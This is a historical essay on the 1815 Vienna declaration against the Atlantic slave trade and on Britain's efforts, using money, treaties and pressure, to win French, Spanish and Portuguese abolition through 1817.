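# The 1815 Vienna declaration against the slave trade, and how a great power imposes a norm on reluctant states

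## Why Britain wanted other states to stop trading in slaves

On 8 February 1815 the envoys of eight European powers signed a joint statement against the African slave trade at the Congress of Vienna, which had met to settle the continent after Napoleon's defeat. Britain had pushed the slave trade onto the agenda. The envoys called the trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality" (quoted in Alan Forrest, *The Congress of Vienna and the Atlantic Slave Trade*) but set no date for ending it.

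Britain then spent about half a century turning the declaration into an effective ban. It paid some of the states that resisted, searched and condemned their ships, and used force against a few. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, rank the campaign as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and date its final success to 1867. That makes it a natural case for studying how a rule, whether against slaving or for the safe development of AI, can come to hold in states that do not want it.

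A declaration like the one of 1815 states a principle and commits its signatories to very little that anyone can check. A treaty binds states to particular acts, often by set dates. Britain wanted something broader than either, a norm, which is a shared standard of what states should or should not do, whether or not the law requires it.

This norm covered only the slave trade, meaning the purchase of captives in Africa and their shipment overseas, and not slavery itself. Forrest points out that not even Britain thought of abolishing slavery in 1815. Africans remained enslaved in Britain's American colonies until the mid-1830s. A British minister could therefore denounce a Spanish captain for landing captives in Cuba while planters in Jamaica still held people whom British captains had landed there a few years before.

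### Who was still shipping captives

A generation earlier, Britain had been the largest carrier of slaves. *The Slave Trade Question in European Diplomacy, 1807-1822* (Hurst, 1966) estimates that in 1790 traders were taking 74,000 captives a year from Africa, of whom the British took 38,000, the French 20,000, the Portuguese 10,000, and the Dutch and Danes 6,000.

By 1814 most of the slave-carrying countries had left the trade, but Portugal and Spain remained. Denmark had abolished its trade early, Britain and the United States had passed bans in 1807, and two decades of naval war had kept French slavers off the sea. Portuguese ships supplied Brazil, and the Portuguese government had issued a paper arguing that the trade should continue until Brazil's population matched the size of its territory. Spanish ships supplied Cuba, which was becoming a depot for the whole Caribbean.

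It is hard to say how many people this involved. According to *Slave trade* in Hansard, the printed record of Parliament's debates, the MP Joseph Marryat, who spoke for merchants and planters connected with the West Indies, gave the House of Commons a figure on 2 May 1814. Citing a report by the African Society, he said that about 80,000 captives a year had left Africa up to 1810, half in Spanish ships and half in Portuguese. Kaufmann and Pape, drawing on later historical work, give an average of 525,000 a decade for 1811 to 1850, or a little over 50,000 a year. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth for 1814, though it averages over forty very uneven years. Marryat's number is also hard to reconcile with Hurst's, since together they imply that Portuguese shipments quadrupled in twenty years, so one of them must be far from correct. By any of these counts, the trade continued after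 Britain left it.

### What the 1807 Act did, and what it could not do

The Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade took effect on 1 May 1807. It banned the trade throughout the British Empire and fined captains up to £100 for every enslaved person found aboard. It did not free people already enslaved in British colonies.

Some British slavers carried on regardless. Forrest reports that Zachary Macaulay, secretary of the abolitionist African Institution, listed 36 suspected slave ships leaving Liverpool in 1809 alone. Others hid behind a foreign flag, usually the Spanish or the Portuguese, and British bankers and insurers went on backing them. The flag mattered because a merchant ship on the high seas answers to the law of the state whose flag it flies, its flag state. An owner who ran up Spanish colours had, at least on paper, sailed out of reach of the 1807 Act. (The Royal Navy seized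 a good many such ships during the war anyway, on legal grounds that foreign governments disputed.)

George Canning, a former foreign secretary, told the Commons in May 1814 that Britain needed the consent even of states with no slave trade of their own. Otherwise, he argued, slavers from other countries would sail under their flags.

The larger problem was foreign competition. Between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape, British ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805–1806 British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. After Britain withdrew from the trade, planters in Cuba and Brazil wanted as many captives as before, and other countries' ships could bring them. Henry Dundas had predicted this in 1792 when he argued for gradual abolition. Marryat said in 1814 that foreigners had expanded their trade in proportion as Britain reduced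 its own.

Abolition put British planters at a lasting disadvantage. They could no longer buy new labourers from Africa, while their rivals could, and this let the rivals open new land and undersell them. Kaufmann and Pape find that in the thirty-five years after abolition British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly 25 percent, while output in the competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. People in the business could already see this coming in 1814. At a petition meeting in Liverpool, the merchant John Gladstone warned that a revived French slave trade would win France the European market for tropical produce. Wilberforce, the MP who had led the parliamentary campaign for twenty-six years, said that the West India merchants had accepted abolition on an implied contract that no one else would enjoy the profits they gave up.

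Merchants and abolitionists now both wanted foreign governments to end the slave trade, which had not been true in 1806. Historians still argue over how much each motive counted. Almost nobody in Britain stood to gain from leaving the foreign trade alone, and that was enough to support the diplomacy.

Smuggling gave the government another reason to want foreign states to end the trade. Smugglers could take captives landed legally on a French or Spanish island to a British one in a short night's sail, so the ban on imports into Jamaica or Trinidad was only as effective as the guard on their coasts.

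### The Paris treaty of May 1814

The war had suppressed much of the slave trade, and peace threatened to revive it. Britain had captured most of France's colonies and stopped slave imports there. On 2 May, with Napoleon beaten and the allies in Paris, Wilberforce persuaded the Commons to ask for a convention of the European powers that would abolish the trade immediately and everywhere. The motion's stated reason was that, without such an agreement, peace would reopen the sea to slavers.

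The treaty that Britain and its allies signed with France on 30 May did nearly the reverse. Under Article 8, Britain undertook to restore the colonies and trading posts France had held on 1 January 1792, in Africa as well as America, except for Tobago, St Lucia, and Mauritius with its dependencies (University of Southampton, *Treaty of Paris*, 2015). In a separate article with Britain alone, France acknowledged that the slave trade was unjust, agreed to join Britain at the coming congress in urging every Christian power to abolish it, and promised to end its own part in five years. Oxford University Press (2015) describes the five-year period as in practice a step back from what Britain had been doing.

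Viscount Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, had negotiated these terms himself. He brought the treaty into the Commons on 6 June, and Hansard records loud cheers at the reading of its title. Wilberforce then said that Castlereagh held in his hand the death warrant of a multitude of innocent people.

Wilberforce objected partly because of the incentives that any delayed ban creates. If a government allows unlimited trade in something profitable for five years before banning it, every trader has a reason to ship, and every planter to buy, as much as possible before the deadline. The delay also gives more people a financial interest in opposing the ban later. In 1814, he said, France had no ships, merchants or manufacturers engaged in the trade and still would not give it up, and by 1819 it would have all three. He asked that France at least cap the tonnage of its slave ships or the number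 of captives sent to each colony. Lord Milton asked what Britain would do if France broke the promise, and whether it would go to war, but Hansard records no answer.

Castlereagh gave his full defence on 27 June, in a debate printed in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*. He had asked France for immediate abolition, then for abolition in three years instead of five, and then for a promise to keep French slavers away from the stretch of African coast that Britain had cleared. France refused each time. Its ministers said that they would decide the question themselves, and that the French public would think it a disgrace to take the colonies back on such a condition. Many Frenchmen, he added, assumed that Britain's real aim was to cripple their colonies. He told the House that "morals were never well taught by the sword". Insisting would have risked the alliance that had beaten Napoleon, for a promise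 that a humiliated France would not have wanted to keep.

The opposition thought Castlereagh had given up his strongest leverage by agreeing to return France's islands. George Ponsonby argued that Britain could have kept them, since an allied army held Paris and refusing to return islands at the end of a war was different from starting one over the slave trade. Samuel Whitbread ridiculed the idea that Russia, Austria and Prussia, which all professed to hate the trade, would break with Britain to revive it.

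The critics seem to have the better argument about Britain's leverage, though they overstated their case. Ponsonby spoke as if Britain held every French colony, but under the treaty Sweden gave up Guadeloupe and Portugal gave up French Guiana, so Britain would have needed both governments to cooperate. Castlereagh's stronger point was to ask why, if France could not be trusted to stop in five years, it could be trusted to stop at once. The treaty gave Britain no means of checking either promise.

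### The petitions, and what they cost Castlereagh

The public reaction was enormous and well organised. On 17 June a meeting at Freemasons' Hall in London, chaired by the Duke of Gloucester, passed resolutions that NCSE's *Abolition of the Slave Trade* reprints from a contemporary monthly magazine. Four days later *You will no doubt have seen, with feelings of disappointment*, a one-page printed letter by Thomas Clarkson from the abolitionists' committee room, suggested that its readers petition Parliament. On 27 June the Commons received a London petition with 38,000 signatures and twenty-four other petitions from around the country. Much of the London text copies the Freemasons' Hall resolutions almost word for word, so the campaign clearly had a template. Hansard's *House of Commons* lists another thirty-seven petitions the next day, including one from the Quakers.

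Forrest, citing the historian Brian Vick, gives more than a million signatures from some 850 communities for the whole campaign. These two days of debates include a signature count only for London, and other estimates of the total may well differ. Forrest also says the abolitionists presented their petition just before the Tsar and the King of Prussia visited London in June, which is hard to reconcile with the batches that reached the Commons on the 27th and 28th. There is little doubt about the campaign's scale, however, and the Commons responded to it. On 27 June it agreed, without a dissenting vote, to ask for a shorter term, for limits on where the French could trade in the meantime, and for a general commitment at the congress to end the trade everywhere within five years at most.

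Castlereagh accepted that motion, saying it would show the world how determined Britain was. But in an October letter to the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, he complained of the "popular impatience" that campaigners had stirred up and were sustaining in England. Forrest reads the letter as a complaint about lost room for manoeuvre.

The petitions weakened Castlereagh's bargaining position because the other powers knew he had to bring home this particular concession, so they could wait or demand something in return. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, knew this. He remarked that for the English the question had become "a passion carried to fanaticism", which the ministry was no longer free to check. But the petitions also made it believable that Britain would not let the subject drop. Without them, the government might well have traded it away for a territorial concession in Europe.

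### What Britain already had in hand

By the time he went to Vienna, three states had already agreed to limit or end their trade. Portugal had agreed in a treaty of 19 February 1810 to restrict its trade to certain regions and to abolish it at some unstated time, and Sweden had renounced the trade by treaty in 1813. The sovereign prince of the Netherlands issued a decree against slaving ships on 15 June 1814 and, according to Hansard, confirmed it in a convention with Britain.

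Sweden and the Netherlands had made the firmest promises. Sweden had little to lose, with only small possessions left in the West Indies, and the Dutch had a good deal to hope for from Britain, which had yet to settle what would become of their captured colonies. Portugal, which still had a large slave trade to protect, had promised least.

Portugal was a reluctant state, one that resists a norm because obeying it would mean giving up something it values. France was reluctant out of pride and the hope of rebuilding its island colonies. Spain and Portugal had colonies that still bought captives every year, and Castlereagh warned the Commons that their colonial interests were so deeply involved in the trade that the mother countries had little control over the question. He said that even a perfect treaty with France would not have removed that difficulty.

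## Getting a common declaration at Vienna

Castlereagh first approached the powers that had no slave trade to give up. On 31 May 1814, the day after the peace with France, he sent a circular asking the ministers of Russia, Austria and Prussia to help abolish the trade at the coming congress. According to Hurst, all three answered favourably within two days. Each hoped for British support in some matter of its own. British abolitionists had urged approaching the powers in much the same order. Forrest describes their plan as recruiting the three powers with no stake, then pressing the Dutch, and only then seeking concessions from Spain and France.

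Tsar Alexander I of Russia was the keenest of the three. In Paris that May he had wanted the peace treaty to include an article on immediate abolition, but Castlereagh, once a stubborn opponent of abolition in the Commons, had not backed him. When Alexander came to England in June, he complained to Wilberforce: "What could be done, when your own ambassador gave way?" The abolitionists gave him and the King of Prussia bound copies of their evidence. Alexander had no slave ships, so he risked little by supporting abolition. Even Russia and Prussia, though willing to condemn the trade, were deeply suspicious, Forrest finds, of Britain's claim to stop and search other countries' ships, which would have given the Royal Navy the means of ending it.

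### Trying to buy France

France was much harder to persuade. In August 1814 Talleyrand instructed the French delegation to treat the French slave trade as a matter for France alone, while allowing them to help Britain where it suited French interests. Before the Congress opened, Britain made him three proposals. First, France would stop buying captives on the north-west coast of Africa, where the war had already suppressed the trade. Second, the two countries would grant each other a right of search, so that the warships of either could stop and inspect the other's merchant ships in peacetime. Third, states would boycott any country that broke an agreed international code on the slave trade. Talleyrand replied blandly that his king was determined to restrain French slaving north of the equator.

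Clarkson then suggested that France might abolish the trade at once in exchange for a colony. Castlereagh suspected Clarkson of manoeuvring the government into making an offer. When the Duke of Wellington, the new British ambassador in Paris, raised the idea with Talleyrand, Talleyrand conceded that he might have casually mentioned something like it to the abolitionist peer Lord Holland, but said he had no interest in it now. Lord Liverpool was annoyed but decided to make the offer anyway, because he feared the reaction at home otherwise. Britain would offer either money or an island, preferably Trinidad. Castlereagh put the offer to Talleyrand on 8 October. Talleyrand ignored it because he thought Castlereagh indecisive and overawed by Parliament.

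Castlereagh disliked this approach, and on 25 October he told Liverpool that Britain would have been nearer to abolition by then if ministers could have used "the ordinary means of influence and persuasion" instead of buying concessions at almost any price. The petitions had weakened his bargaining position, but ordinary persuasion had failed in Paris in May, and it is doubtful that any concession would have won France over that autumn. Hurst reports that hostility to abolition was so open in the French legislature, above all in the Chamber of Peers, that the authorities let British merchants fit out slave ships at Nantes and Bordeaux.

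By November Castlereagh was trying to outnumber France instead. Hurst describes a memorandum of 21 November in which Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands declared for immediate and complete abolition and for acting together against France. If France would not stop at once, they would press it to stop in three years instead of five, and they would press Spain and Portugal as well. Hurst cites a paper that Castlereagh sent to Liverpool, so the memorandum may have been closer to a British plan than to a text that seven governments had agreed. In December France made a small concession and forbade its subjects to trade in slaves between Cape Palmas and Cape Blanc on the West African coast. The war had already cleared the trade from roughly that stretch, so the French gave up a trade they would have had to rebuild.

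### The quarrel over who should sit

A Committee of Eight handled the main business of the Congress. Its members were the powers that had signed the Paris peace: Britain, France, Russia, Austria, Prussia, Sweden, Spain and Portugal. On 14 December France proposed that the committee set up a commission on the abolition of the slave trade. The French government then announced that it had met its treaty promise to support Britain on abolition.

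The Portuguese envoy, Count Palmella, immediately objected that only powers with sugar colonies should sit on the commission. The Spanish envoy, Labrador, agreed, and the argument became so heated that the committee dropped the commission and adjourned.

Palmella's rule would have decided the outcome in advance by excluding Russia, Austria and Prussia, and probably Sweden, whose West Indian possessions were tiny. Britain would have been alone against France, Spain and Portugal. With all eight powers present, five favoured abolition and three resisted.

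Spain and Portugal had some grounds for objecting to the votes of states with no stake in the trade. Austria had no planters to ruin, so its vote for abolition put only other people's property at risk. The same complaint arises when states without an industry vote to regulate it. But France had already promised, in its separate article with Britain, to urge abolition on every Christian power, which made the matter general from the start. And any state could shelter slavers under its flag, as Canning had told the Commons in May, so the consent of states that did not trade in slaves was valuable in itself.

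Castlereagh waited a month. Disputes over Poland and Saxony had brought the allies close to war, and he needed Tsar Alexander's support on the slave trade while opposing him over Poland. Even so, the two had a cordial talk about abolition on 2 January 1815. On 16 January Castlereagh brought the question back to the Committee of Eight and managed to keep it a general one, on which all eight powers could speak and vote. The committee declared itself a special conference on the slave trade. It met again on 20 and 28 January and on 4 and 8 February, and kept a protocol, or agreed minutes, of each meeting.

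The right to vote was of limited use. Castlereagh had told Liverpool in October that the Congress could never take decisions by majority, because its members were sovereign states negotiating with each other. Five governments could embarrass the other three but not bind them, so any declaration had to be one that Talleyrand, Labrador and Palmella would sign.

### What Castlereagh asked for and what he got

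Castlereagh's most forceful idea was a boycott. States that had given up the slave trade would shut out the colonial produce, chiefly sugar, of states that had not. He had already used the threat on Spain, telling Sir Henry Wellesley, the ambassador in Madrid, on 1 August 1814 that Britain might boycott Spanish colonial goods if Spain held out. In October he proposed a general version to the continental powers.

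The scheme would have given Russia and Austria a way to act against the trade. They had no navy off Africa, but their subjects bought sugar. Cuban planters who could not sell in much of Europe would have had less use for new captives, and nobody would have needed to stop ships. But Britain stood to gain, because closing European markets to Cuban and Brazilian sugar would have sent buyers to Jamaica. French defenders of the trade, as Forrest notes, were already accusing Britain of using abolition to impose its commercial dominance, and Castlereagh's scheme was likely to reinforce the charge.

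Castlereagh did better on the African coast, through separate bargains. On 22 January, during the conferences, he signed a treaty with Portugal and paid heavily for it. Its first article, as printed in The Gazette, barred Portuguese subjects from buying slaves on the coast north of the equator.

Castlereagh also wanted the powers to keep meeting about the slave trade after they left Vienna. They did so later and in another form, at the London conferences of 1816 to 1819. De Graaf, de Haan and Vick (2019) describe these conferences as the first planned meetings of ambassadors in the system that grew out of Vienna, and as part of Castlereagh's effort to make abolition an international concern.

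Hurst, who cites all five protocols, concludes that they produced no deadline and no means of enforcement. The following compares Castlereagh's aims with the text that the eight powers signed on 8 February.

| What Castlereagh wanted | What the reluctant states did | What the powers signed on 8 February |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed early date: at once, or three years for France | France kept its five years; Spain and Portugal spoke of eight | No date; each power may judge its own term, and the powers will negotiate the final one |
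| An immediate ban on part of the African coast | France closed Cape Palmas to Cape Blanc by its own regulation; Portugal closed the coast north of the equator by treaty; Spain offered limits on where its ships could buy | Nothing |
| A standing conference to follow up | No commitment at Vienna; ambassadors met in London from 1816 | No standing body, only a promise of further negotiation |
| Exclusion of the colonial produce of states that held out | France rejected a boycott before the Congress; Hurst records no agreement to one at it | Nothing |
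| A mutual right of search | France refused; Forrest adds that Louis XVIII would not discuss maritime rights at Vienna | Nothing |

Each concrete concession Castlereagh had obtained by February 1815 came from a government acting alone, under pressure or for payment. Together, the eight powers agreed only to a declaration with no concrete commitments.

### The text of 8 February 1815

The declaration, reprinted in French in culture.fr's *Déclaration des huit Cours* (2014), begins by condemning the trade. The envoys wrote that "just and enlightened men of all times" had regarded it as repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality, rather than calling it repugnant in their own name. Histories in English tend to leave out the attribution, which makes the condemnation sound firmer than it was.

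The declaration immediately adds an excuse, that the circumstances in which the trade had arisen and the difficulty of ending it suddenly could cover "up to a certain point" what was odious in continuing it. This let Spain and Portugal sign a condemnation without confessing to a crime, as it did Britain, which had been a leading carrier in the trade for a century.

The envoys then appealed to public opinion, writing that the public voice had risen "in all civilised countries" to demand an end to the slave trade as soon as possible. This overstated the agreement in Europe in 1815. Hundreds of British towns had produced petitions, but Forrest finds opinion in France much more evenly balanced, with many people thinking the trade an economic necessity. The phrase was still useful as pressure, because a government that kept the trade would have to explain why its country should still count as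 civilised.

The next clause contains a stronger admission. The envoys stated that all the powers with colonies had, one after another, recognised "the obligation and the necessity" of abolishing the trade, whether by legislation, treaty or other formal engagements. Spain had condemned the trade in a treaty with Britain in July 1814, and Portugal had promised eventual abolition in 1810. Neither commitment amounted to much on its own. In the declaration, both governments acknowledged an obligation in front of six others, and a foreign secretary could cite that acknowledgement to them for years.

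The part of the declaration that ought to commit the powers to action is softer. In the names of their sovereigns, the envoys proclaimed a wish to end a trade that had "desolated Africa, degraded Europe and afflicted humanity". They considered universal abolition particularly worthy of their attention. They said they sincerely desired to help carry it out as quickly and effectively as possible, with the zeal and perseverance that so fine a cause deserved and by every means at their disposal, but they named none of those means.

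The reluctant states got what they wanted in the declaration's reservation. The envoys wrote that they expected their sovereigns to pursue the honourable aim of abolition with due regard for the "interests, the habits and even the prejudices" of their subjects. These subjects were planters in Cuba and Brazil and shipowners in Nantes, Lisbon and Havana, and the reservation did not consider the interests of the enslaved people on the ships. The envoys concluded that a general declaration could not decide in advance the date each power might think most suitable for itself, and that the date for ending the trade everywhere would be negotiated.

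"Even the prejudices" is an odd thing for a government to claim for itself. It reads as if one side wanted the phrase as an excuse and the other was happy to leave it in.

After leaving the date of abolition open, the envoys limited that concession slightly. They promised to neglect no means of securing and speeding up the negotiation, and declared that the sovereigns' "reciprocal engagement" would be fulfilled only when their joint efforts had completely succeeded. They closed by inviting other governments to support them, especially those that had already abolished the trade, which by then included Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States.

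### Whether it bound anyone

The case that the declaration was binding rests mostly on that last promise. "Reciprocal engagement" and "contracted" are treaty terms, and the envoys wrote that their courts had duly authorised them. They also defined when the engagement would end, which would have been unnecessary if they were only expressing a sentiment. On 9 June 1815 the powers attached the text as Annex XV to the Final Act of the Congress, the treaty that also redrew the map of Europe. On this reading, each sovereign owed the others universal abolition and had discretion only over how quickly to achieve it.

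On the opposite reading, little in the declaration could have been enforced. Because the powers chose their own dates for abolition, none could be late, and one that went on trading could claim, with support from the text, that it was showing due regard for its subjects' habits while negotiations continued. Hurst concludes that each state remained free to decide according to its national interest, and Forrest classes what Castlereagh brought home as statements of intent.

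A British judge took a similar view. In March 1816 a British warship captured the French slaver Le Louis off West Africa, and the owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London. In December 1817 Sir William Scott accepted that the ship had been slaving but ordered its return to the owners, because Britain had no treaty with France that allowed such a capture. He observed that the powers at Vienna had condemned the slave trade without abolishing it. Although Britain had pushed for the declaration, Scott found no rule in it that he could apply to a ship.

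Oxford University Press' *Vienna and the abolition of the slave trade* takes a position between the two. It finds that the only concrete obligation in the text is to start negotiating about general abolition. Yet it credits the declaration with introducing abolition as a principle of general international law, which made the declaration a point of reference for the later campaign.

The declaration seems to have created mainly a duty to negotiate. The eight powers committed themselves to abolishing the slave trade and to further talks about it, but not to any particular act by any date, so nobody could have shown that one of them was in breach. Britain did gain standing to complain. Before February 1815 a French or Spanish minister could answer a British complaint by calling the trade a domestic matter, as Talleyrand had in August 1814. Afterwards that answer contradicted his own government's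 signature. Castlereagh used this standing in December 1817, when he cited the declaration in calling on Austria, France, Prussia and Russia to take the matter up again.

### Napoleon's decree and the restored king

Castlereagh left Vienna soon after the signing. After meeting him on his return, Wilberforce admitted privately, "I believe all done that could be done". Other abolitionists were disappointed. When the Commons debated the Congress on 20 March, the opposition member who opened the debate still called the renewal of the slave trade the "one bloody blot" on the previous year's Paris treaty (Hansard, *Address Respecting The Congress At Vienna*).

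Castlereagh had made one more attempt to persuade France in mid-February. Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, still held the throne of Naples, and Louis XVIII wanted a fellow Bourbon there. Castlereagh offered to pay Murat to abdicate if France would abolish its slave trade immediately. Talleyrand recommended the idea to the king, writing that the English "mania" for abolition would draw Britain closer to France over Naples. Unlike Trinidad, this was something the French government wanted, and it might have worked.

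Napoleon escaped from Elba, landed in France on 1 March 1815 and entered Paris on the 20th, the day of the Commons debate. On 29 March he decreed the abolition of the French slave trade with immediate effect. The decree banned new slaving expeditions from French ports and colonies, and banned bringing newly traded captives into the colonies for sale. Owners whose ships had already sailed could complete the voyage and sell their captives.

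Napoleon had restored slavery in Guadeloupe and French Guiana in 1802, and historians do not think he had since become an abolitionist. Hurst thinks he hoped to win British support for his return to power. Forrest thinks he was also recasting himself as a man of the people in the tradition of the Revolution. The decree gave up little in any case, since a war with Britain would soon have driven French slavers off the sea again. The cartoonist George Cruikshank drew him in a pulpit as a Methodist preacher, shuddering at the slave trade before a group of disgruntled soldiers. Most English abolitionists were pleased nonetheless, and one contemporary praised him for having "put an end to that idle discussion at the Congress of Vienna".

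Talleyrand, still in Vienna for Louis XVIII, kept conceding as little as he could. According to Forrest, Britain proposed a clause for the final treaty that promised immediate abolition north of the equator. Talleyrand reworded it so that the king would consent only once he was sure the state and needs of his colonies allowed it. "We ceded nothing," he assured Louis, "and nevertheless the English are content with us."

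The allied victory at Waterloo on 18 June weakened France's bargaining position, because Louis now owed his throne to foreign armies for the second time in fifteen months. On 26 July Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, without France, concluded an agreement that the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London lists as the *Protocol on the abolition of the slave trade by France*. The next day Castlereagh argued to Talleyrand that Napoleon's decree banning the trade was still in force, because Louis had given assurances during his exile at Ghent that the French slave trade would cease.

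The argument was awkward for a British foreign secretary. Britain had fought to establish that Napoleon had no right to rule France, and Castlereagh was now holding the lawful king to one of Napoleon's laws. Talleyrand rejected the argument on 30 July, replying that all of Napoleon's decrees were void, but he admitted that the king had abolished the trade. Britain thereby got the promise it had failed to get in Paris, in the autumn talks or at Vienna. France had given up its five years of further trading, and Louis could present the decision as his own.

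Louis did not order the confiscation of ships that brought captives into French colonies until January 1817, and French merchants went on supplying foreign colonies. The changes of 1815 meant little to the owners of the Cultivateur, a ship fitted out at Nantes. She sailed for Africa from Saint-Nazaire on 1 April 1815, three days after Napoleon's decree. A British schooner seized her at Bonny, in what is now Nigeria, and took her to Plymouth. In November the High Court of Admiralty released her, and her owners received an indemnity. In May 1816, ten months after Talleyrand had told Castlereagh that the king had abolished the trade, she set out for West Africa again to buy slaves.

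## Winning consent from Spain and Portugal with money and delay

France had promised to give up its slave trade without receiving anything in return, but Britain had to offer Spain and Portugal money, territory, trade or delay to win their consent. By the end of 1817 Britain had obtained a ban on Spanish and Portuguese slaving north of the equator and a date for Spain to end the rest of its trade. Portugal never named a date for ending the rest of its own.

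### The case that Labrador and Palmella made

The Spanish and Portuguese envoys at Vienna, Labrador and Palmella, could not easily defend the slave trade itself, because both their governments had already condemned it. In a treaty article printed in Hansard, the king of Spain had agreed in 1814 with Britain's view of its "injustice and inhumanity". The envoys argued instead about time, fairness and British motives.

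Spain and Portugal argued that Cuba and Brazil needed labour. Alamino's *O Congresso de Viena, o tráfico de escravos* (2017) reports that Palmella rejected a five-year limit as too short for so large an economic change. The Portuguese government had been blunter before it depended on British help against Napoleon. Sousa's *Anti-Slave Trade Cruzader* reports that in 1807 the chief minister, Araújo, told the British envoy that abolition was "utterly impracticable at present". He added that Portugal had no means of collecting public opinion, a dig at the British system.

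The planters were right about who would lose money, as the decline of British West Indian sugar after 1807 showed. But Cuba and Brazil needed new captives mainly to grow, and that argument could justify continuing the trade indefinitely. The Portuguese paper that proposed keeping the trade until Brazil's population matched its territory would have allowed it for a century or more. At best, the need for labour justified a period of adjustment.

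According to *Winning the War and Losing the Peace* (Royle, 2021), Labrador also complained that Spain held fewer slaves than Britain held in Jamaica. Royle adds that British planters had twenty years' notice of abolition and used it to increase their number of slaves considerably. The complaint was fair, since Britain was asking Spain to do at once what its own Parliament had taken two decades to do. But the extra slaves did not stop British planters from losing ground, and a similar delay for Spain would have done far more harm than the unfairness did. With about 50,000 captives carried across the Atlantic each year, another twenty years of the trade would have meant a million more.

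Many Spaniards thought that Britain's real motive was commercial. They had some evidence, since West India merchants had said openly in 1814 that foreign competition worried them. Even Wilberforce later defended a payment to Spain by predicting "commercial advantages by the opening of a great continent to our industry", according to Hansard. Still, a government that cared only for profit would hardly have abandoned the trade in 1807, when its ships carried about half the captives. The suspicion mattered mainly in bargaining, because a Spanish minister who expected every concession to help a competitor had good reason to ask for money.

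The complaint about British cruisers was the strongest. Under the 1810 treaty with Britain, Portuguese subjects could buy captives only in Portugal's own African territories. British captains seized Portuguese ships for trading elsewhere, although the two governments disagreed about which parts of the coast were open. They also seized Spanish ships, and Royle mentions a Spanish protest over two slavers from Barcelona that were operating legally. Britain could search neutral ships as a belligerent during the war, but no state gave it that right in peacetime until Portugal did in 1817. British ministers could not really contest the complaint, and they paid damages to both countries.

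Palmella and Labrador had also argued that only the colonial powers should judge the question, but they lost that argument in January 1815. Labrador applied the principle inconsistently, since he thought it incredible that the Congress would take up the Atlantic trade and do nothing about the North African corsairs who enslaved Europeans. By the same principle, a state without a Mediterranean coast would have had no say over the corsairs.

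He did resist Castlereagh's proposed boycott of colonial produce and threatened reprisals. Royle writes that the motion for the boycott carried with the Tsar's support, but the declaration did not include one, so the vote cannot have committed anyone to much.

### Portugal in January 1815

Castlereagh settled with Portugal in two agreements signed at Vienna on successive days. The first, which The Gazette printed as *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*, is dated 21 January 1815. Britain promised £300,000 for Portuguese ships that its cruisers had detained before 1 June 1814 for alleged illegal slaving. The money would go to a person chosen by Portugal's Prince Regent, and Britain gave up any say in its use. Shipowners who had lost vessels would have to apply to their own government.

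The second agreement, of 22 January, dealt with the trade. Its text, reprinted as *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, contains these exchanges:

| Portugal gave | Britain gave |
|---|---|
| A ban on buying captives anywhere on the African coast north of the equator, with six months for ships already at sea from Brazil | Cancellation of whatever Portugal still owed on a £600,000 loan of 1809 |
| A promise that the remaining trade would supply only Portugal's own colonies | Orders to keep British ships from interrupting that trade south of the equator |
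| A promise to fix the date of complete abolition in a later treaty | An end to the 1810 treaty of alliance |

Sir William Burroughs, an MP who spoke on the Spanish payment in 1818, valued captives taken from Spanish slavers at £75 each. At that rate, the £300,000 equalled the value of 4,000 captives, or about a month's shipments across the whole Atlantic. The cancelled loan was a further benefit, though the treaty does not specify how much of the £600,000 Portugal still owed.

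Britain had asked Portugal to abolish the trade in five years. The talks moved to eight years, then settled on a ban only north of the equator. Alamino calls the result a triumph of Portuguese diplomacy, because it left the southern trade open until some future agreement. The treaty is hard to reconcile with Sousa's description of Portugal between 1808 and 1820 as virtually a British protectorate, unable to refuse any request. The Portuguese court had moved to Rio de Janeiro to escape the French, so it now lived among the people who bought the captives, and it seems to have feared them at least as much as it feared Britain.

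Britain was also slow to pay. It still owed the £300,000 in July 1817, when the two governments signed a further convention that let each navy search the other's merchant ships. Britain agreed to pay half six months after the new convention was ratified and the rest three months later, with 5 per cent annual interest from the ratification of the original promise.

The 1817 convention also specified where the trade remained legal. Portuguese ships could buy captives in east Africa between Cape Delgado and Lourenço Marques, and in west Africa between 8 and 18 degrees south. They could also buy at Molembo and Cabinda, a little further north, where Portugal claimed rights. (The treaty wrongly places these two on the east coast.) Brazil's planters therefore kept two very large sources of labour, Angola and Mozambique.

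### Spain from 1814 to 1817

Spain gave up little in its first concession. In 1814 it promised to stop supplying captives to other countries' colonies, while its own ships went on supplying Cuba. That October Labrador offered to limit Spanish buying to the coast south of ten degrees north. This would have left open the Gold Coast and the ports around the Niger delta, some of the busiest slaving coast in west Africa. He also spoke of ending the trade in eight years. Castlereagh later told the Commons that Spain had never pledged itself to that date, which was only when its king might find it convenient to make arrangements.

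Labrador had no specific instructions on abolition, so Britain negotiated in Madrid as well. It offered Spain £850,000 and a loan of ten million dollars for immediate abolition, but Spain refused. Royle describes the ten million dollars as the payment for abolition, but Castlereagh, who had made the offer, called it a loan in addition to the £850,000. The ten million dollars was worth a little over £2 million at the usual rate.

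Three years later Spain accepted less than half the cash and no loan. Castlereagh complained that the old offer had hung like "a millstone about the necks" of the British negotiators, since Spain took it as the starting point. The negotiators answered that Britain had spent the money fighting Napoleon. Spain's position had also weakened. Royle reports that war debts took a third of its revenue by 1816, and both France and Portugal had moved towards Britain.

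The Spanish treaty of 23 September 1817, reprinted under the same title as the Portuguese one, *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, worked as follows:

- Spain banned its subjects from buying captives north of the equator as soon as the two governments exchanged ratifications. Ships that had already left had six months to finish their voyages.
- Spain would abolish the whole trade on 30 May 1820, with five more months for ships that had cleared port lawfully before then.
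- Britain would pay £400,000 in London on 20 February 1818, in one sum.

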